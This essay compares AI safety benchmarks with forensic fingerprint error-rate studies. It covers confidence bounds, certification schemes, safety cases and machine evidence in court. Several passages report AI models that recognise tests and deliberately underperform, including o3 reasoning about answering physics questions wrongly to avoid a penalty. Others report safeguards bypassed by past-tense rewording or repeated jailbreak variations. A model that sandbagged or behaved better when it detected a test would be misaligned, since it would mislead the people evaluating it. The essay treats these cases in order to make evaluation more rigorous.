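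People who build safety benchmarks know about these problems. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), developers described lasting doubts about whether results carry over to real use, and trouble getting human raters to agree on what belongs in the data. One called the safety benchmarks she had seen "quite lacking". Those working in companies said they still needed safety tests for important decisions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that a score can then become the actual justification for releasing a system, even if the benchmark's developers never intended that.

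### Leaked questions and recognised tests

The Miami-Dade researchers tried to keep examiners from looking up the answers. Keeping answers secret is harder in AI testing. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which Yu and colleagues note may include test items meant to be kept out of training. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists such contamination as one reason tests and real use can diverge.

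A system that has trained on a benchmark's items may pass them without having the general ability or caution the benchmark is meant to measure. Rerunning the benchmark will not expose this, because the system can repeat what it learned. Some test makers keep most of their questions private so that they can test systems on items the systems have not seen. Kelly and colleagues released only about 20 percent of their questions.

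Rewording old test items also helps. Bengio and colleagues report that putting a harmful request into the past tense can get around a model's safety training. This does not prove that the model had seen the original wording, but it does show that refusing one wording is weak evidence that the model will refuse another.

Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Bengio and colleagues say that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that models in experiments have sometimes performed below their ability. If a system takes more care during tests, its safety score will be too high. If it holds back during a test of dangerous abilities, it will look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

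The fingerprint studies had a similar weakness, since all the examiners knew they were taking a test. Suppose an AI system recognises 80 percent of test prompts as tests and never fails on those, but fails on 1 percent of the prompts it takes for real ones. In a benchmark of 520 prompts, only 104 would provide information about real use. The system would have a 35 percent chance of completing the benchmark with no failures, compared with 0.5 percent if it treated every prompt as real. After such a result, the upper confidence bound on its failure rate in real use should be 2.8 percent instead of 0.57 percent.

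Nobody knows how many prompts a system recognises as tests. As the Houston laboratory did with its examiners, testers can try to make test items hard to tell from ordinary work, for instance by basing them on real conversations. Logs may also help. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model included a plan to answer physics questions wrongly, because doing too well would bring a penalty. A pass or fail score would have shown only that the model got them wrong. But a model may not write such a plan down, so a log without one is weak evidence that the model did its best.

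### Where examiners and AI systems differ

Some of the differences make a single AI test more informative than a single fingerprint study, and others make it less so:

| | Fingerprint examiners | AI systems | Effect on the evidence from one AI test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who takes the test | Volunteers of varying skill | One system with identical copies | Stronger |
| Repeating the test | Slow and expensive | Cheap | Stronger, but only for the same items |
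| Record of the work | Conclusions and some notes | Full logs | Stronger if outsiders can read them |
| Prior exposure to the answers | Researchers can usually prevent it | Hard to rule out | Weaker |
| Reach of a flaw | Mostly one examiner's cases | Every copy | Weaker |
| Change over time | Usually gradual | Sudden, with each update | Weaker |
| Deliberate attempts to cause errors | Rare | Common | Weaker |

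The results of the firearms and fingerprint studies depended heavily on whether a few weak examiners happened to take part. Testing an AI model avoids this problem because copies with the same settings have the same chance of failing on a given prompt, even when randomness makes their answers differ.

But this also means that a flaw in one copy is a flaw in all of them. Bengio and colleagues warn that a few models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so one fault can cause failures in all these fields at once. A weak examiner can do great harm, but only in the cases that examiner handles.

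Shared flaws make a second opinion less useful too. A second fingerprint examiner catches many mistakes because people differ in training and judgement, but a second copy of the same model will often repeat the first copy's error. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the second copy won't catch any errors. A different company's model should do better, but Bengio and colleagues note that even separately developed models may share weaknesses.

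A developer can replace a model overnight, leaving the old result as evidence about a different, if related, system, whereas an examiner doesn't change much from one month to the next. Even a careful tester can end up with the wrong version. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers that were supposed to come from Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact version, settings, prompts and date of access. Benchmarks are cheap to rerun, which partly makes up for frequent updates, provided that someone reruns them before people rely on the new version.

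The most important difference may be that people deliberately look for an AI system's failures, whereas a burglar can't submit a thousand variations of a fingerprint until an examiner makes a mistake. Suppose an AI system gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 1,000 independent variations of a request. A user who asks once will almost never see that answer, but someone who tries 1,000 variations has a 63 percent chance of getting it. That person can then publish the wording that worked, and it may work on every copy of the system. An upper bound on the failure rate from a fixed set of prompts therefore does not limit how often a determined attacker will succeed.

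### A test of the very system that people will use

The best argument against the comparison is that a forensic study samples a profession, while a benchmark tests the system that people will use. A profession's average error rate can't show that a particular examiner is competent. A benchmark run is more like giving the examiner in the case a test with hundreds or thousands of questions, which would be better evidence than any court has had about a fingerprint examiner. On this view, lessons from the 109 volunteers in the Miami-Dade study have little bearing on software.

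Much of this is right. If testers and users have the same system, a benchmark run avoids one of the largest uncertainties in the fingerprint studies, which is whether the volunteers were typical or a few bad examiners stayed away.

The system testers evaluate often differs from the one people use, which combines a model with instructions, tools, filters, search settings and an access route. Encarnación and colleagues found differences after changing only the access route and the search setting, and one scaffold moved two models' sycophancy scores in opposite directions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that developers may never have tested a safeguard with the permissions and components of the deployed system, and concludes that testers should assess the configured system and its operating conditions.

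Even when the system is the same, the test items are still a sample. The coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* did not change between sessions, yet about two thirds of the variation in its results came from differences between tasks. Similarly, if we test the right examiner on 24 latent prints, we learn a lot about that examiner and those prints, but much less about the next print.

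The argument holds best for a narrow and stable use. Suppose a company sorts customers' emails with a fixed version of a system, using fixed instructions and tools. It tests the system on 3,000 emails drawn at random from the previous month, and reviewers find no serious errors. The upper bound on the serious error rate is then about 0.1 percent. If next month's emails are similar and nobody is trying to fool the system, that bound applies almost directly to the company's own use. No fingerprint study supports such a direct claim about casework.

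The company can make this claim because it sampled from the work the system will do. The developer of a general chatbot cannot draw a random sample of next year's prompts, and some users will be looking for failures the benchmark missed.

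## What a safety certificate may rest on and what it may say

A hospital that buys a general chatbot has to rely partly on other people's tests. None of the main public schemes in Europe and the United States certifies an AI system as safe because of a single benchmark run. The closest equivalent is a grade from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The grade comes from one benchmark, but it is not a safety certificate.

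People may still use benchmark results as if they were certificates. The Box Commons wrote in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), a response to draft US guidelines, that evaluation results increasingly inform third-party credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance. One comment can't show how common this is, but in all three uses someone who did not run the test has to act on the result.

### What the existing schemes ask for

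| Scheme | How many tests | Who tests | What they disclose | When to retest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | No fixed number | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | A detailed report to the regulator | When a change undermines the case for safety |
| Draft US benchmark guidelines | No fixed number | Anyone who runs a benchmark | Methods, results and uncertainty, all voluntarily | No binding rule |
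| US pre-release framework | Unpublished | The government, with the developer's consent | Nothing to the public | Unpublished |
| MLCommons' AILuminate | 12,000 private prompts | MLCommons | A grade | The grade covers only the version tested |

Only the EU's AI Act of 2024 places legal duties on developers. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods and try to provoke failures. The article doesn't set a minimum number of tests or a maximum failure rate.

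Developers can sign the code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, with at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office can ask for more. Five examples let an official see what a test looked like, but they are a poor check on the scoring. If the grader had misjudged one answer in 20, all five examples would be correctly graded 77 percent of the time.

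Developers who sign the code must also use independent outside evaluators, unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They must update the report if they have reason to think its argument no longer holds, for instance because they have given the model new tools. For their most capable models, they must update it at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed. These rules deal sensibly with frequent model updates, although the developer is the first to judge whether a change matters.

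The Act provides for certificates in the ordinary sense for some high-risk systems, including certain biometric ones. An outside body examines the developer's documentation and quality controls, so the certificate does not depend on one benchmark. It can last four or five years, depending on the type of system, but a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For software that developers update often, that requirement matters far more than the expiry date.

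In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft voluntary guidelines on benchmarks, written by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. It recommends such benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money. These organisations are also the least able to follow up a doubtful result.

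In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers go through the draft's practices in detail. The draft recommends that testers quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims and consider publishing results for each item. It treats the number of attempts per item as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated attempts to be a basic requirement, and argue that "single-run results should not be presented as establishing reliable capability."

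They have a good practical reason. Suppose two agents each complete 90 percent of tasks, but one always fails the same tenth while the other fails a different tenth each time. A company can keep the predictable agent away from the tasks it fails, but it can't do this with the unpredictable one, and a single run would not reveal which agent it had. In the researchers' more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally. Those models are old, so the finding may not hold for current ones.

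An international network of AI institutes, NAAIMES, also published advice on automated evaluations in July 2026. The advice (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover attempts to break a system's safeguards or the interpretation of results. In the Miami-Dade case, the errors were counted correctly, but the resulting figure was misinterpreted.

### A pass mark that nobody can see

The US pre-release framework has a different purpose from a safety certificate. Under the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials use a classified benchmarking process to assess how capable a model is at cyber operations. If it is capable enough, the director of the National Security Agency designates it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.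 The order expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

A low score on this benchmark therefore lets a model avoid further scrutiny, much as a clean result on a safety test would. If testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, or the model holds back, a dangerous model could escape the designation. The order does not specify how many tests officials must run, how they should allow for error or when they should retest an updated model.

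The framework might answer these questions, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in autumn 2026 the administration also refused to give key documents to a nonprofit group, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit.

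Keeping the questions secret is reasonable, because developers could otherwise train their models on them, and a published test of hacking skills might help attackers. These risks don't justify hiding how many questions there are, how officials deal with uncertainty or what triggers a retest. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell whether a model avoided the designation by a comfortable margin or by luck.

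Independence is also a concern. PCAST wanted people with no stake in the outcome to run or oversee forensic studies. The US centre that wrote the benchmark guidelines, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This does not show that anyone changed a result, but it makes the centre's independence less certain. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the government may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. Such a body would know the technology well, but its members would profit from lenient standards.

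### What a grade from one benchmark means

MLCommons launched AILuminate in December 2024. It tests a chatbot with prompts in 12 hazard categories and uses an automated grader to flag answers that break the benchmark's rules. The 12,000 prompts that count towards the official grade are private, which makes them harder to train on.

A system earns the top grade, "Excellent", if it gives rule-breaking answers to fewer than 0.1 percent of prompts. A system with 11 such answers out of 12,000 would qualify, at 0.09 percent. But even if the prompts were independent, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its true rate would be about 0.15 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that its true rate is below 0.1 percent, a system could give at most six rule-breaking answers.

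The lower grades compare a system with a reference system. "Good", for example, means the system gives between half and one and a half times as many rule-breaking answers as the reference. This helps a buyer choose between products, but the buyer can't tell from the grade alone how often a system fails. If the reference system is poor, a system graded "Good" could give many harmful answers.

AILuminate is much larger than the eight test suites that Kaur compared, the largest of which had 2,100 items. Its size reduces sampling error, but the benchmark can't show how a system behaves in long conversations or with tools unless its prompts test those things.

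### Combining evidence in a safety case

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways have long used safety cases. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers break that main claim into smaller claims and give evidence for each.

Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent handle refunds. Its main claim is that the agent will not cause serious financial loss, and it supports this with three smaller claims:

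- The agent rarely tries to pay a refund that the customer is not owed.
- The payment system blocks any refund above $200 unless an employee approves it.
- Staff find wrong payments within a day and can stop further ones.

A benchmark run is evidence only for the claim about the agent's behaviour. Engineers can test the payment limit directly, and it should hold even if the agent behaves much worse than expected. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends this kind of separation, in which a model may propose an action but another system must authorise it. It also recommends that safety cases report how a system performs over time in realistic work, because an attacker can spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages.

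Safety cases are appealing when no single test is conclusive, but several weak pieces of evidence can look strong together even when one flaw undermines them all.

Suppose a developer runs three tests, each of which an unsafe system would pass 20 percent of the time. If the results are independent, an unsafe system will pass all three 0.8 percent of the time. But suppose one unsafe system in ten recognises tests and behaves well in all of them, while the rest pass any given test about 11 percent of the time. Each test still wrongly passes 20 percent of unsafe systems, but about 10 percent now pass all three, almost 13 times as many, and a fourth test of the same kind would barely reduce that share.

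This is the same mistake as multiplying the error rates of two fingerprint examiners who look at the same confusing print. The objection is strong against safety cases that consist of similar benchmarks. It is weaker against the refund example, because a model that recognises tests still can't get around a working payment limit. Reviewers should therefore ask what could make each piece of evidence misleading, and whether the same thing would also make the others misleading.

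They should also consider who wrote the argument, because a developer who wants to release a product is likely to look harder for evidence that it is safe than for evidence that it isn't. An outside reviewer with access to the system can look for evidence the developer may have missed.

### Why refusing takes less evidence than approving

Suppose a regulator will approve a system only if it gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 percent of a certain kind of prompt. Testers run 520 independent prompts and use the usual 95 percent standard:

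| Harmful answers | What the test shows |
| --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 | The true rate is below 1 percent |
| 2 to 9 | The true rate could be on either side of 1 percent |
| 10 or more | The true rate is above 1 percent |

After four harmful answers, the regulator can't say that the system exceeds the limit, because the observed rate is only 0.8 percent. But the developer has not shown that it meets the limit either, and that is reason enough to withhold approval.

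A regulator can justify putting the burden of proof on the developer when releasing an unsafe system is much worse than delaying a safe one. If it is 100 times as bad, the regulator should refuse certification whenever the chance that the system is unsafe exceeds about 1 percent. A regulator who starts from even odds should therefore refuse unless there is strong evidence that the system is safe. Even one who starts out 99.5 percent sure of its safety should refuse after a test result that is three times as likely from an unsafe system as from a safe one, because that result raises the chance that the system is unsafe from 0.5 percent to about 1.5 percent.

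Companies sometimes act on this principle. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

A developer can also hold a model back without knowing how often it would misbehave with real users. Measuring that would take a representative sample of real tasks, but failing the developer's own safety standard is reason enough to wait. A model's ability to recognise tests also matters less for this decision, because if it misbehaves when it may have detected a test, there is little reason to expect better behaviour when it detects none.

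A bad result can still be wrong, as the faulty answer keys in τ-Bench show, so testers should read the logs before accepting a failure. But a developer's finding against its own product is more credible than one in its favour, because the developer loses money by reporting it.

Refusing certification is more disruptive once a model is in use. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models that were already available, Mythos and Fable. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary. It was apparently a response to Amazon's report of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), and officials had no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous.

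One confirmed jailbreak proves that someone can get past a safeguard, but it does not show how much harm they could then do or whether rival models that stayed on the market were safer. Those questions matter more after release, when customers already depend on the system.

A low standard of evidence also gives officials room to abuse their power. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president could secretly hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the risk would exist under any president. The think tank accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, and wants mandatory disclosure and court review. These safeguards suit a low threshold for refusal. Officials could act quickly on incomplete evidence, but would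 have to give their reasons and tell the developer what further evidence would change the decision.

### Writing a certificate for 520 clean answers

Suppose a tester sends 520 prompts to a fictional chatbot called Harbour and finds no harmful answers. Its developer would like to announce the result as follows:

> Harbour is safe.

The test does not support this claim, which covers every version of Harbour, every user and every kind of harm, with no time limit. Even for prompts like those in the test, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 0.57 percent if the prompts are independent. At a million such prompts a day, that would allow up to 5,700 harmful answers.

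Suppose also that the prompts came from 52 templates with ten versions each. With the moderate similarity that Kaur assumed, the bound rises to about 1.1 percent by the more cautious of the two corrections. The tester could then write:

> On 1 December 2026, Northfield Testing sent each of the 520 English prompts in its Harmful Requests Test to Harbour 3.1 once. The developer paid for the test. We used the developer's API with its standard instructions, web search off and the safety filter on. Harbour refused 431 prompts and answered 89. Two people read every response and found none harmful under our published definition. This was our only run of the test on this version. For similar prompts, the true rate of harmful responses could plausibly be as high as 1.1 percent. This figure allows for similarity between the prompts, but not for mistakes by our reviewers. We did not test other languages,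 long conversations, web search or deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards. This statement expires on 1 June 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model or its instructions, tools or filters.

NIST's *New Report*, which announces a publication on statistical models for AI evaluation, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. Here, the count of zero out of 520 describes the fixed set, and the 1.1 percent bound applies to similar prompts. The certificate should give the count first so that readers don't mistake the bound for the observed rate, as many people did with 1 in 18.

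The number of runs is easy to leave out, and it can change what a result means. If Harbour gives harmful answers to 1 prompt in 500, it has a 35 percent chance of a clean result on 520 independent prompts. If the tester ran five such sets of new prompts, the chance of at least one clean result would be 89 percent. A developer who published only the best run would mislead readers about the system, even if the report of that run was accurate. PCAST's rule that researchers must fix their analysis in advance addresses the same problem.

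The bound on the true rate also depends on the reviewers' accuracy. If they miss one harmful answer in five, the bound should rise from 1.1 to about 1.4 percent. The tester can estimate how many they miss by mixing in answers already known to be harmful, much as the Houston laboratory mixes mock evidence into its casework.

Reporting refusals helps keep buyers from taking a clean result as evidence that Harbour is useful, because a chatbot that refused every request would also have a clean result. Buyers need a separate test with harmless requests to find that out.

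Naming the exact version can be difficult. Encarnación and colleagues reached GPT-5.3 Instant through an API name ending in "latest", which a developer can later reassign to a different model. They collected all their responses within a week to limit the effect of such changes. A tester should record a fixed version if the developer offers one, and the test dates if not.

Readers should also know who ran the tests and who paid for them. The Canadian government notes in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that developers, outside evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers have different interests and disclose different things. A sponsored result may still be correct, but readers need to know about a possible conflict of interest to allow for it.

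The six-month limit is a judgement, since no calculation shows when a test result becomes too old. The result could become outdated even if Harbour stays the same, because users may start asking it different things and attackers may find new methods. The clause about changes to Harbour matters more, because an update the day after the test could make the result obsolete.

### Whether such a certificate is too narrow to be useful

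A hospital manager may reasonably complain that this certificate doesn't settle whether staff may use Harbour. The tester has supplied a list of things that nobody tested, and busy readers may skip it and remember only that Harbour passed. A short verdict would be easier to act on, and people do rely on simple approval marks for other products.

Shortening the statement would not give the manager more evidence. A simple mark works when people have agreed on what a product must withstand and have tested for it. For a general chatbot, they would first have to agree on which uses the mark covers and how many failures are acceptable in each.

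The manager can get a better answer by gathering evidence about the hospital's own use. Suppose 50 employees try Harbour for a month, and reviewers find no harmful answers in a random sample of 1,000 of their conversations. The upper bound for that use is then 0.3 percent, or up to six conversations with a harmful answer per day if the hospital has 2,000 conversations a day. The certificate's upper bound of 1.1 percent would mean up to 22, and it applied to a different kind of prompt.

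Whether six a day is acceptable depends on what Harbour does. It might be tolerable if the worst outcome is a confusing bill that a clerk will correct, but it would be intolerable if Harbour set drug doses. The Princeton researchers similarly say that an agent with 90 percent accuracy may be suitable for assisting a person but not for working alone. The manager could therefore approve Harbour for billing questions only, require a clerk to check its answers, and keep reviewing a random sample.

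Separating the test statement from the decision also makes it clearer that Northfield Testing is responsible for the accuracy of its report and the hospital is responsible for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Monitoring usually detects harm after it has happened, which is too late if a single failure could be catastrophic. A developer also can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work. Limiting release to a small group of trusted users may leave out anyone who would try to misuse the system. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to trusted partners on 26 June 2026, at the government's request, and within two weeks the administration had reportedly cleared a broad launch. A preview like that can reveal common faults, but it is a weak test of what determined attackers will find. For the gravest risks, the developer needs good evidence before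 any release, and waiting is safer than releasing without it.

### When an AI system's output becomes evidence in court

Courts may soon have to judge the reliability of AI systems directly. If a fingerprint examiner testifies that two prints match, Rule 702 requires the judge to consider whether the examiner's method is reliable. A prosecutor might instead offer the output of a program that compares prints, with no expert to explain it.

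Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close this gap. It would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet Rule 702's reliability standards if Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence from a witness. The proposal exempts the output of simple scientific instruments. The federal courts' rules committee opened it for comment from August 2025 to February 2026. Under the normal rulemaking timetable, no version of it could take effect before December 2027.

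Under the committee's draft note, judges would consider whether the system's training data are representative enough for the case, and whether anyone has validated the system in similar enough circumstances. This partly meets PCAST's idea of validity as applied. A judge could learn little about a match to a smudged print from a good average score on clear ones. The prosecutor should have to show how often the same version of the program falsely matched prints of similar quality, and in how many comparisons.

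One objection is that the rule might encourage parties to do without experts, leaving nobody for the other side to cross-examine. A judge can reduce that risk by demanding proper proof of reliability, which will often require an expert. The defence should also be able to test the program. An examiner who has seen a latent print can't look at it afresh, but the defence could rerun the same version of the program on the disputed prints, then run it on hundreds of similar pairs known to come from different people.
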